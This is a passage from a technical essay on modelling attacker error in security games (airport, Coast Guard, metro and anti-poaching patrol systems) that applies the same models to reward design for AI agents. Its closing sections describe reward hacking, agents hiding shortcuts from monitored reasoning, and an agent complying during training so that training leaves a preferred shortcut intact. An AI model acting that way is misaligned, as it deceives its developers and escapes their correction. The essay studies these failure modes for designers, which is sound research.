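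Attacks are too rare for their frequency to show reliably whether a security system works. Suppose an airport can expect one attack every ten years. It has a 61% chance of having no attacks in the next five years, and a system that halved the risk would raise that to 78%. Five years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the system works. Taylor and colleagues add that researchers generally cannot measure deterrence, since they would have to know how many attacks the security prevented. Switching a system on and off to compare the results would be impractical at best and could be unethical. For these reasons, security agencies rely heavily on expert opinion. When the US aviation regulator ranked seven ways of evaluating airport security, an average of experts' ratings came first.

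IRIS applies the same attacker model to a much larger problem, assigning air marshals to international flights. Marshals can take only flights that connect, and the value of each flight depends on factors such as its route and number of passengers. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial with 2,571 flights in one week. Entering four payoffs for each flight would have required 10,284 numbers, so the developers had officials rate general attributes instead, which required only 114 numbers. This made the system practical, but an error in rating an attribute affects every flight that shares it.

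The air marshal service did not publish its internal review of IRIS, but the US Congress's auditors have examined some of its other decisions. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that the service's performance measure lacked two key attributes of a good measure. It also found that the service had used professional judgment instead of a risk assessment to choose which domestic areas to focus on and how many resources to give them. GAO later recorded that the service had acted on its recommendation to consider risk. The finding about domestic flights is not an assessment of IRIS, which was built for international ones, but it does show that an agency can use an optimizer for its schedules while making the larger allocation decisions by professional judgment.

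### Quantal response in the port of Boston

PROTECT schedules Coast Guard boat patrols. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the first security system in use to rely on quantal response. Risk analysts estimated the damage an attack could do at each target in the port. The designers grouped the targets into nine patrol areas and let crews carry out shorter or longer activities in each. Longer activities were more likely to stop an attack.

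The developers had no attacks in Boston from which to estimate λ. Coast Guard experts ruled out an attacker who chooses at random and one who never makes a mistake, and settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. At 4, the simulated attacker already concentrated on a single target. The software uses a single λ, and the developers picked 1.5 because the resulting schedule had the highest average payoff across that range.

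They also made the game zero-sum, so an attacker's mistakes cannot hurt the defender. The only reason to use quantal response is then to exploit those mistakes, at the risk of doing worse if the attacker makes few.

In a small example of the trade-off, one boat guards two docks. If an attack hits an unguarded dock, the Coast Guard loses 8 at the first dock or 2 at the second. The attacker gains whatever the Coast Guard loses, and an attack on a guarded dock gives both sides zero. The best-response schedule guards the first dock 80% of the time, which makes the docks equally attractive to the attacker. The best schedule for λ = 1.5 guards it about 84% of the time.

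| Time at the first dock | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 1.5 | Loss at λ = 4 | Loss, perfect attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 84% | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.68 |

The quantal schedule leaves the second dock slightly too exposed and relies on the attacker not always noticing. It does better when λ is below about 3.5.

Shieh and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on their model of Boston, with λ between 0 and 6. The quantal schedule beat the best-response schedule over the range the Coast Guard considered realistic. Random patrol schedules and schedules designed for a random attacker did well at λ = 0 but quickly fell behind as λ rose.

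This also tested quantal planning against the robust approach, although the developers did not describe it that way. In a zero-sum game, the ε-optimal response that hurts the defender most is always the attacker's best response, so the robust commitment is the same as the standard one for every ε. In Boston, quantal planning therefore beat robust planning against simulated attackers who followed the quantal formula with roughly the λ that the planners expected. A fairer test would have included attackers who follow some other rule.

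The developers also added three kinds of noise. When attackers misjudged coverage by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, the quantal schedule's payoff rose and its lead over the other schedule widened. Errors in the attackers' payoffs helped both schedules, because attackers then sometimes chose targets where an attack did the Coast Guard less harm.

Errors in the Coast Guard's own patrols had the opposite effect. With these errors, the quantal schedule outperformed the best-response schedule at every λ tested. The best-response schedule makes several targets equally attractive, so if crews miss some patrols, one of those targets is likely to have too little protection. The quantal schedule usually has only one target at the minimum payoff, which makes it less sensitive to missed patrols. This is a stronger argument for PROTECT's schedule than the attacker's errors, because the Coast Guard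 knows it sometimes has to pull crews off patrols. But the advantage depends on how the schedule spreads its coverage, and a planner could allow for missed patrols directly without the quantal model.

Shieh and colleagues also published patrol records from before and after the change. Before it, patrols peaked on the fifth day of the week and dropped on the second, and crews visited some valuable targets often on one day and rarely on another. Under PROTECT, the dip disappeared and crews covered the more valuable areas more steadily. These records show that crews followed a less predictable schedule with better priorities. A best-response schedule might have produced much the same pattern, so the records cannot show whether quantal response was the better model.

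The Coast Guard had a team of mock attackers assess the port from the viewpoint of a terrorist group. The team judged that deterrence had improved, though Shieh and colleagues give no figures. The team had also advised boat crews on how to patrol and helped persuade the developers to drop the assumption of a perfect attacker, so it was assessing changes it had helped make. Crews reported more illicit activity after PROTECT began, with no extra boats or staff; no reports had been documented before. Shieh and colleagues credit both the system and the team's advice.

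Some early doubts about the schedules came from misunderstanding randomness. One user noticed that no patrol in a 60-day test began at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the software was broken. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, any given hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up, so on average about two hours will be missing. The developers had to explain this before the users would trust the system.

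The Coast Guard judged PROTECT a success in Boston and, according to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (2013), went on to evaluate it in New York. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports a further expansion to Los Angeles and Long Beach. Defense Media Network notes that the planners chose Boston partly for its simple, constrained geography, which made it a favorable place to start.

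PROTECT's developers relied on the early laboratory experiments, before MATCH outperformed plain quantal response. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, suspected that the weakness of quantal response was its use of expected payoff, which PROTECT also uses.

### Fare evasion on trains

Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro could board without passing through a gate, and patrols checked whether they had paid. Fare evasion there is much easier to study than terrorism, because many passengers choose every day whether to pay and each patrol produces data. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) points out that a large share of riders might consider evading the fare, so the defender faces a huge number of followers.

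TRUSTS assumes each rider compares the fare with the expected fine. If a ticket costs $1.50 and the fine is $100, a perfectly rational rider pays whenever the chance of inspection is above 1.5%. Under quantal response, half the riders would evade the fare at 1.5%. If λ is 1 per dollar, inspecting 3% of trips would reduce evasion to 18%. So a transit agency that plans for perfectly rational riders may inspect too little, much as the designer in the bonus problem pays too little at x = 2.

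The patrols also have to be practical. Yin and colleagues simplified their schedules so that officers could follow them, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department began trials. But officers who stopped to write a ticket could miss their next train, and then they could not use the rest of a fixed timetable. If each of ten steps in a patrol had a 10% chance of being interrupted, only 35% of patrols would go as planned. *Game theoretic randomization for security patrolling* found that even small disruptions such as these can have a large effect in some settings.

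Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, solved this by planning the patrol as a Markov decision process. Officers get a rule for what to do next from any station at any time, including after a delay, instead of a timetable. In this model, the leader acts over many steps and makes errors, while the followers still respond perfectly.

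Once patrols could continue after interruptions, the researchers could run a controlled comparison on the trains, one of the first for any security game. Officers caught more fare evaders with the researchers' schedules than with random ones. This is better evidence than the airport arrests because the schedules were tested under similar conditions. But the number of captures measures how well patrols find evaders, and it might fall if a schedule persuaded more riders to pay. A short trial also gives riders little time to notice a change and adjust.

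Train networks face other offenders besides fare evaders, and one attacker model does not suit them all. *Opportunistic Security Game* (2017) describes criminals who repeatedly look for chances to commit crimes, know little about the patrol schedule and react to what they see at the time. The Los Angeles researchers later combined patrols against fare evasion, crime and terrorism in one system, with different models for different threats.

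### Predicting where poachers set snares

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, predicts where poachers will strike and suggests patrol routes. Poaching produces far more data than terrorism does, but rangers record only what they find in the places they patrol.

Suppose two areas each contain 20 snares, and each day of patrolling finds a tenth of those that remain. Ten days of patrols in the first area would find about 13 snares, and two days in the second would find about 4. Poaching would appear three times as common in the first area, although the areas differ only in the number of patrols. A model trained on these records would assign even more patrols to the first area.

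Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues introduced the CAPTURE model in 2016 to try to correct for this. It separates the chance that poachers attack an area from the chance that rangers notice the attack. The chance of an attack depends on the area's features, recent patrols and earlier attacks, and this part of the model resembles quantal response. The chance that rangers notice depends on how thoroughly they search. The researchers tested the model on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda.

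A year later, Kar, Ford and colleagues proposed INTERCEPT, which replaces the behavioral theory with a combination of decision trees. Each tree classifies areas using a series of simple questions about features such as distance from a road, and the model adjusts for nearby attacks. In a comparison of 41 models over two years of data from the same park, INTERCEPT predicted attacks better than CAPTURE and the other models based on quantal response. Rangers could also read and check its rules more easily.

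That result counts against the quantal formula, but only as a way to predict attacks. A decision tree can learn which kinds of area poachers avoid and which they return to, without assuming that they weigh rewards against risks. But it may not predict well how poachers would respond to patrols unlike those in the data, which a defender needs to know when planning new patrols.

Rangers tested INTERCEPT's predictions for a month. They found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that poachers had not yet set. The predictions therefore led rangers to real poaching, but the test did not measure what the same effort would have found elsewhere.

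A five-month trial of a later model in the same park came closer to answering that question. Rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometers, in areas with both high and low predicted rates of snaring, and found more snares and snared animals where the model had predicted more snaring. Unlike the first test, this trial could have shown the model to be wrong. But correctly predicting where poachers set snares doesn't necessarily reduce poaching, because poachers may move.

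The developers later tested PAWS in Uganda's Murchison Falls park and in the Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, and again the predictions separated areas of higher and lower risk. By then the software also estimated how uncertain each prediction was. Calculations from past data suggested that patrols that took this uncertainty into account would find about 30% more snares on average. This version of PAWS combines the two approaches by using a statistical model of the poachers and guarding against errors in that model. In 2020 the developers were planning to make PAWS available to about 800 parks through SMART, software that many rangers already used to record their patrols.

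In theory, a defender could learn how poachers behave from much less data. De Nittis and Trovò describe a method that needs responses to only three patrol strategies. But it assumes that the defender can measure the share of attacks each target receives under each strategy, and that this share never falls below some minimum. In some parks, records with no sign of poaching outnumber those with one by as much as 200 to 1, and rangers cannot tell whether an area they did not visit was safe.

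### Better predictions and worse patrols

Even an accurate model of the attacker may not lead to a good patrol. Using data from experiments with human players, Ford and colleagues showed in 2015 that the models that predicted attacks best did not always produce the best defense. This happens because only some prediction errors change the patrol.

Suppose rangers can protect one of two areas. A successful attack does 10 units of damage in the elephant area and 4 in the antelope area, and the actual chances of an attack are 30% and 60%, respectively.

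| | Elephant area: chance of attack | Antelope area: chance of attack | Area protected | Expected loss in the other area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | 30% | 60% | Elephant | 2.4 |
| First model | 20% | 60% | Antelope | 3.0 |
| Second model | 50% | 80% | Elephant | 2.4 |

The first model is more accurate, with a single error of 10 percentage points, but that error sends the rangers to the wrong area. The second model is off by 20 points in both areas and still sends them to the right one.

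Ford and colleagues found that the variety of the data mattered more than the amount. If past patrols exposed attackers to only a few combinations of coverage and reward, a model can predict behavior well under those patrols but fail under new ones, as happened in the poaching game described earlier.

Perrault and colleagues responded in 2020 by changing how the model learns. The usual method fits a model to predict attacks, then computes the best patrol against the predicted attacks. Their method computes the patrol during training and adjusts the model according to how well that patrol would protect the targets. In the example, this would penalize the first model for underestimating attacks on elephants and largely ignore the second model's errors. In their experiments, the method gave the defender a higher expected payoff than the usual one when data was limited.

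One weakness of the method is that it requires an estimate of how attackers would have responded to patrols that nobody carried out. The training data can provide this only if earlier patrols were varied enough. The method also ties the model to one set of values. If the park later decides that antelopes matter more, a model trained for decisions about elephants may produce poor recommendations, whereas an accurate forecast would still be useful.

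A reward designer faces the same choice when modeling an agent. In the bonus problem, the model needs to predict the shortcut rate accurately near the bonus the designer will choose, which is usually between 2 and 4. Its accuracy at a bonus of 0 or 9 matters little. A designer with limited data should therefore test bonuses between 2 and 4 instead of spreading the tests evenly.

### Adoption and the attacker model

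Agencies adopted these systems for reasons that had little to do with how attackers make mistakes. Ordóñez and colleagues report that security officials already knew people are bad at creating random schedules and wanted a tool to do it. Officers disliked the first dog patrol schedules because they were too detailed, and preferred a version that left them some discretion. Coast Guard crews objected similarly to patrols planned target by target. ARMOR presented its output in a spreadsheet, which the police already knew how to use. Agencies kept using both ARMOR, which assumes a perfect attacker, and PROTECT, which assumes an imperfect one, so continued use shows that staff find a system useful but not which assumption is more accurate.

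The field evidence is strongest for replacing predictable or unweighted schedules with optimized random ones. None of these field trials compared a best-response, a robust and a quantal schedule, and the two-dock example suggests why such a test would be difficult. Against an attacker with λ = 1.5, the Coast Guard loses about 4.0 on average if it splits the boat's time equally between the docks. The best-response schedule reduces this loss to 1.60 and the quantal schedule to 1.54. If daily losses typically varied by 30% around their average, a few days would be enough to show that either schedule beats the equal split. Distinguishing the best-response schedule from the quantal one would take more than 900 days of each, assuming the usual standards for a statistical test.

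Those numbers also assume an attack every day. Real terrorist attacks are too rare for the comparison to be possible, and even with fare evasion it would take years. A reward designer may be able to make the comparison in an afternoon, because a trained agent can face the same choice thousands of times under each reward and the designer can see every choice.

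## Evidence from reinforcement-learning agents and language models

A designer would run that comparison by raising the bonus for task A in small steps and recording how often a trained agent takes the shortcut. An agent that tolerates only losses below ε stops taking the shortcut once the margin reaches ε. Each extra unit of bonus adds λ to the log odds that a quantal-response agent chooses task A. Researchers have mostly kept payoffs fixed or set them at two or three levels, but several of their experiments still show whether an agent's errors follow either pattern.

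### Contracts for trained agents

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) trained a designer and an agent together. In each state of a Markov decision process, the designer offers payments that depend on the outcome of the agent's action, because it cannot see the action. In one example, the agent can take an action that costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or a free action that succeeds 10% of the time. A success is worth about 1.56 to the designer. If the designer pays 1 for each success, the agent is indifferent between the two actions. The designer then earns 0.5 on average if the agent takes the costly action and 0.06 if it takes the free one, which is less than the 0.16 the designer would earn by paying nothing.

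Creating a margin costs more here than in the bonus problem because the free action sometimes earns the payment too, so each extra 0.1 of payment adds only 0.08 to the margin. Ivanov and colleagues prove that adding small extra payments, which they call nudging, can limit the designer's loss to an amount proportional to the training errors. This limit grows as the outcomes of different actions become harder to tell apart.

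In the first test, on randomly generated game trees, the trained designer earned within 1–2% of the optimum without nudging, although it aimed for the optimal action in only about 90% of states. But the agent in this test was a program that always played an exact best response, so the test measured only the designer's errors.

Ivanov and colleagues' second experiment used agents that had to learn. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. Each earns 1 for a coin of its own color and 0.2 for one of the other color, so selfish players take coins that are worth more to their opponent. The designer recommends actions and pays the players to follow them, aiming to make the recommended action the best choice whatever the other player does. New players trained from scratch under these payments followed the recommendations in 80–90% of states, and their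 combined reward came close to the best possible. The payments totaled just over 30% of that reward. Paying out the same amount as a fixed share of every reward did much worse.

Players departed from the recommendation in a tenth to a fifth of states, yet on average they earned about as much as they would have by always following it. These averages don't show whether players departed less often where doing so would have lost them more, as quantal response predicts. On a smaller grid, the designer needed a form of nudging to get good results, so the incentive margin still mattered.

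Later work often assumes a bounded loss without testing it. Helou lets both sides learn, and simulations illustrate that even coarse payments can correct inefficient behavior, but the guarantee requires the agent to have low regret. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) defines a language-model follower's error as its shortfall from the best policy in a restricted set. It does not claim that a small shortfall protects the leader's payoff. Showing this would require a further argument, such as Lin and Chen's square-root bound. If the restricted set is poor, a follower can also be close to the best policy in it and still lose a lot overall.

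An agent that is still learning may fit neither model. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies UCB, a standard learning rule that favors actions with a high average payoff so far and actions the agent has rarely tried. Suppose such an agent has done task A 100 times for a bonus of 1 and taken the shortcut 100 times for a payoff of 2. If the designer raises the bonus to 3, the agent must do A another 100 times before its average payoff from A reaches 2. Until then, it may often take the shortcut, even though A's payoff is now higher by 1. Someone fitting λ to those choices would call the agent erratic, although it is following a fixed rule and responding to old bonuses. A designer who knows the rule can exploit this by shaping the agent's history before changing the bonus.

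### Language models at a tie

Quantal response predicts that an agent splits evenly between two options of equal value. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran a close test of that prediction by having six current models play matching pennies. In this game, one player (Row) wants the two choices to match, and the other (Column) wants them to differ. Foster multiplied Row's prize for matching on one option, Top, by k. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every k, because each player's mix depends on the other's prizes.

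At k = 2, the game treats Row's two options alike. On average, the models chose each about half the time because Foster's design put each option first in half the prompts. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 chose the first option in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

A designer who offers a bonus of 2 to an agent like this would earn 8 if the prompt mentions task A first and nothing if it mentions the shortcut first. Quantal response predicts earnings of 4 for either order, which is correct on average but wrong in almost every individual case.

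Gemma 4's immediate answers, given without reasoning, also show what happens as the prize grows. The table gives the share of replies that chose Top when most prizes were $100 or $200. (The prizes were hypothetical.)

| Prize multiplier k | Top listed first | Top listed second | Both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 85% | 92% |

Gemma 4 behaves as if the first position had a value of its own, which the prize must outweigh. Once the prize is large enough, the choice flips almost completely. At k = 8, the model chose Top at least 90% of the time in five of the six wordings that listed it second, and 17.5% of the time in the sixth. This pattern is closer to a best response with a built-in preference for the first position than to the gradual shift of a quantal curve.

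Prize size had little effect. When Foster multiplied every prize by ten, no model's average share moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. When answering immediately, Qwen3.8 chose Top 67% of the time at k = 4. If a fixed λ had produced that figure, and the model's expectations about its opponent had stayed the same, multiplying the prizes by ten would have raised it to over 99%.

Reasoning made the models more predictable. At k = 8, each of the six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% of the human subjects in the original experiment. In a sample of replies, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 correctly computed the equilibrium mix every time and then argued for a single action.

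Language models' difficulty with randomizing is a problem for anyone who wants one to act as the leader, since most security schedules rely on randomness. When told to pick an option with a stated probability, the reasoning models nearly always picked the likelier option. A random-number tool cut their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the game itself, some models skipped the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at the two higher prizes. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied a sample of their choices could earn 4–14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. A security agency should therefore compute the probabilities itself and draw the schedule with ordinary software.

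### What a fitted λ measures

Several researchers have estimated λ for language models directly. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) used a bluffing game among other tests. Each player receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The table gives the results for the five models with usable data. The bluff rate covers rounds in which the player's number was 3 or less.

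| Model | Fitted λ | 95% interval | Bluff rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93–1.31 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73–1.00 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.86 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.58 | 73% |

The intervals are narrow, but the λ values describe responses to payoffs that the models never faced. The fit assumes a payoff proportional to the number claimed, whereas in the actual game the higher claim wins 3 points whatever its size. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun looked only at whether a model bluffed, the fitted λ fell to about zero for almost every model, and quantal response predicted new games little better than chance and less well than a constant bluff rate for each model.

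The models also didn't follow the equilibrium, in which a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fitted λ was zero for all six models with usable data. A λ of zero normally means random choice, but these models cooperated at least 85% of the time. They consistently chose the action with the lower payoff under the formula, and the closest fit quantal response allows for such behavior is λ = 0. This is the same warning sign as an agent taking the shortcut nine times in ten at a bonus of 3.

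The wording of a game can affect a language model's behavior more than the payoffs do. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways without changing the rules. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65–67% under the two plainer ones, while Claude Haiku bluffed 58–59% of the time under all three. Only the original used the word "bluff", but the other two also showed the legal range of claims more clearly, so the cause of GPT-4o-mini's change is uncertain.

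Their paper also corrects its first version, which reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma. In 78% of the model's turns, a limit on response length cut off its reasoning before it answered, and the software recorded the missing answer as a decision to defect. The published λ therefore mostly reflected how the software handled missing answers.

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted a more elaborate model to 22 older language models in 13 games. The fitted model assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about their opponents, and that a player who reasons k steps has a λ proportional to k. Their τ is the average number of steps, not a temperature.

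The results varied so much between games that no single number describes a model. GPT-o1 scored 4.7 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive one. GPT-4o scored 1.9 with high stakes and 0.7 with low stakes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 1.1 to 4.3 in the basic competitive game but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 0.5. Jia and colleagues played each game 30 times and fitted two parameters to it. In a game with two actions, the data consist of at most one number per player, the share of plays in which that player chose a given action. Two parameters can reproduce such data, so a good fit does not test the theory.

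Comparisons of λ also go wrong when studies measure payoffs in different units. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) notes that human experiments typically give a λ between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. When payoffs are around half a cent, the same behavior corresponds to a λ between 800 and 3,200 per dollar. The airport game's λ of 0.76 falls within the 4 to 16 range after rescaling, because payoffs there spanned about 20 points and 0.76 × 20 is about 15.

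*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) drops the payoff formula and treats each player as a black box that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over actions or messages. This model can represent the effects of order and wording that λ can't capture. But it doesn't predict how behavior will change under a new incentive, which a designer needs to know.

### Temperature, entropy bonus and λ

λ cannot simply be read off a model's settings. The same exponential formula appears in several places, but the settings control different things.

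When a language model generates text, it gives every possible next word a score, and the software divides the scores by the sampling temperature T before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that at a margin of 1 and T = 1, a model chooses task A 73% of the time, which is a log odds of 1. At T = 0.5 the log odds double and the model chooses A 88% of the time. At T = 2 the log odds halve and it chooses A 62% of the time. An experimenter would report a λ of 1, 2 or 0.5 respectively, although the model and the bonus are the same.

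This rule holds only for one-word answers. If the model reasons first, the temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and the final answer may depend on a choice made hundreds of words earlier. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran Claude Haiku at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1 and found bluff rates of 57%, 65%, 50% and 55%, but there were too few games to show a trend.

A higher temperature can also make a model look more strategic than it is. In Foster's experiment, it moved choices toward an even split, which happens to be Row's equilibrium at every k. It did not lead Column to equilibrium at the higher prizes, where the equilibrium is to play Left a quarter or an eighth of the time. A higher temperature also did not make the models follow stated probabilities.

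An entropy bonus, by contrast, applies during training and changes the model itself. If training with a bonus of τ = 0.5 reached its optimum for a single choice, the agent would have a λ of 2 when sampled at T = 1 and a λ of 1 when sampled at T = 2. If training stopped early, the agent's λ could not be inferred from either setting.

The penalty β for departing from a reference policy complicates the estimate further. In Wang and colleagues' political example, the tuned model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time when that answer has a reward advantage of 1, because the reference policy rarely gives it. Fitting plain quantal response to that figure gives a λ of −1.2. With a reward advantage of 3, the same calculation gives 0.27, but the model's sensitivity to reward, 1/β, is 1 in both cases. Comparing how often the model gives the neutral answer at the two rewards recovers this sensitivity,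 as comparing two bonuses did for the agent with a private value.

Lowering the temperature makes a model more repeatable without making it more reliable. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its errors are independent across tries, it gets all five of five tries right on 77% of the questions. At a temperature near zero, it would repeat almost every answer, so it could get all five tries right on 95% of the questions, but it would get the other 5% wrong every time.

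One trial per task is not enough to distinguish these two cases, because an agent that does the right thing once may still fail on a later try or when the task is reworded.

### When the error is in the reward

When a reward misdescribes what the designer wants, a more capable agent can do more harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. In one, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic, although the real goal was to shorten journeys. Agents with larger networks learned to block the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left other cars waiting to merge. More capable agents often earned a higher reward while serving the real goal less well, and in some cases this shift came suddenly as capability increased.

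Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and the optimizer saw only smaller models trained to imitate it. As optimization went on, the true score rose and then fell. When they simply generated many answers and picked the best, the change in the true score followed

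d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2 and is back where it started at d = 4. Wang and colleagues prove that if every reward lies between 0 and B, the KL divergence is at most proportional to B/β, which gives the designer two ways to limit it. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping the training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance.

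The soft response formula shows why a reward can work well at one value of λ, defined here as 1/β, and badly at another. Suppose a reference policy gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a good one 49% and an exploit 1%. The reward is 0 for the poor answer, 2 for the good one and, by mistake, 3 for the exploit.

| λ | Poor answer | Good answer | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
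| 1 | 12% | 84% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 86% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 11% | 89% |

At λ = 1, the reward appears to work, and the exploit looks like an occasional mistake. The exploit becomes more common as the agent improves, because it earns the highest payoff. A larger bonus for the good answer helps only if it exceeds the exploit's reward, so the designer has to know that the exploit exists.

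Developers can sometimes remove an exploit instead. For one test of its model GLM-5.3 on 1,507 tasks, the Chinese company Z.ai deleted all data from Git, which records a program's past versions, and blocked all but essential websites. It said it did this to prevent the agent from cheating. Removing exploits works no matter how strongly the agent responds to reward, but developers can only remove the ones they think of.

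Penalizing an exploit can teach an agent to hide it rather than abandon it. If a developer penalizes shortcuts that a model mentions in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

In the bonus problem, this amounts to splitting the shortcut into an open version and a silent one. Suppose that task A and both shortcuts are each worth 2 and the agent has a λ of 1, so it chooses each a third of the time. A penalty of 2 on the open version cuts its share from 33% to 6%, but the silent version's share rises from 33% to 47%, so shortcuts as a whole fall by only 20%. A designer who counts only open shortcuts would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by 81%. If both shortcuts were worth more than A, a perfect agent would switch to the silent version and take as many shortcuts as before.

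Neither a tolerance ε nor a low λ describes such an agent well, because its behavior may be very close to a best response to the reward that training actually applied. The large loss falls on the designer, who rewarded one thing while wanting another.

### Agents that reason about their training

An agent may also look beyond its current reward and consider how its actions in training will affect later versions of the model. It could then act to protect goals that it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The agent might not mention any of this in its written reasoning, so searching that reasoning and finding nothing would not be reassuring.

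Such behavior would differ from random error because it depends on what the agent believes about training. Suppose the designer offers a bonus of 3, and the agent thinks that taking the shortcut now will make later versions more likely to take it. If the agent values that effect at 5, it will take the shortcut at any bonus below 7. This looks like the private value discussed at the start, except that it disappears whenever the agent believes training is over. An estimate of λ or ε made while the agent believes it is being trained would therefore be wrong when it believes training is over, and vice versa.

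The opposite case would be harder to detect. An agent that wanted to keep taking the shortcut in later use might do task A throughout training so that training would not change it. The designer would see no errors, conclude that the margin was ample, and possibly reduce it. More training samples would only strengthen that conclusion. The remedy in *Learning to Lead* for agents that hide their preferences would help only if the agent discounted the future.

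An agent can also reason incorrectly about its training. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. It would then try to earn a reward that the designer never set. Misperception is usually a reason to allow for a small ε, but here the agent has the sign of the reward wrong, so its loss could be as large as the payoffs allow.

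OpenAI also found that by the end of one phase of reinforcement learning, some of this reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. As a result, they could not simply exclude the cases in which it did.

### How far the analogy with human attackers goes

A reward designer can sample an agent far more easily than a security agency can observe attackers, but repeated choices by one model contain less information than the same number of choices by different people. Foster collected 480 replies for each set of prizes and role, 40 to each of 12 wordings. If a model always gives the same answer to the same wording, those replies are equivalent to only 12 independent observations. If replies to the same wording have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 23. At that correlation, 500 replies are equivalent to about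 10 independent observations if a designer tests five wordings 100 times each, and about 167 if the designer tests 100 wordings five times each.

Correlated errors also change the risk. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent receive the same instruction, and 5% of possible instructions lead this model to take the shortcut. If each copy erred independently, about 50 would take it, and almost never more than 75. If the copies all respond alike, all 1,000 have a 5% chance of taking it together. Average earnings are the same in both cases, so the same bonus maximizes them, but a designer who could absorb 50 failures may not survive 1,000. Human attackers are not copies of one another, though they may share habits. Foster adds that an opponent who learns one copy's habits can use them against every other copy.

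The agents also change faster than people. Trained intelligence experts had only a slightly higher λ than online workers, and players of the metro game improved gradually over 50 moves, but AI developers replace the whole agent at once. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls the rise in that model's test scores "somewhat astounding". Those scores are not estimates of λ, but a model better at finding high-scoring solutions may also find more exploits. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could estimate λ for five models in the bluffing game. OpenAI has since retired one of them, and Google has deprecated another.

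The effect of a new λ depends on the reward. In the bonus problem, a designer who keeps a bonus tuned to λ = 1 when the successor's λ is 4 earns only 0.6 less than with a retuned bonus, and still earns more than before. With the flawed reward in the last table, the same change in λ cuts good answers from 84% to 47%. Rahman and colleagues' simulations, in which the quantal schedule beat the standard one even with the wrong λ, are closer to the bonus problem because their attackers always valued the same targets.

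A new release can also change what the agent responds to, since the two models reacted differently to the same rewording. A designer would therefore have to repeat the test for each release, using at least three bonus levels and many wordings, and compare the slopes as well as the error rates. If each unit of bonus raises the log odds of task A by the same amount whatever the wording, one λ is a reasonable summary. If the agent switches abruptly at a different bonus for each wording, as Gemma 4's immediate answers suggest, the designer needs a bonus above the highest of those thresholds, and testing more wordings will tend to reveal higher thresholds.
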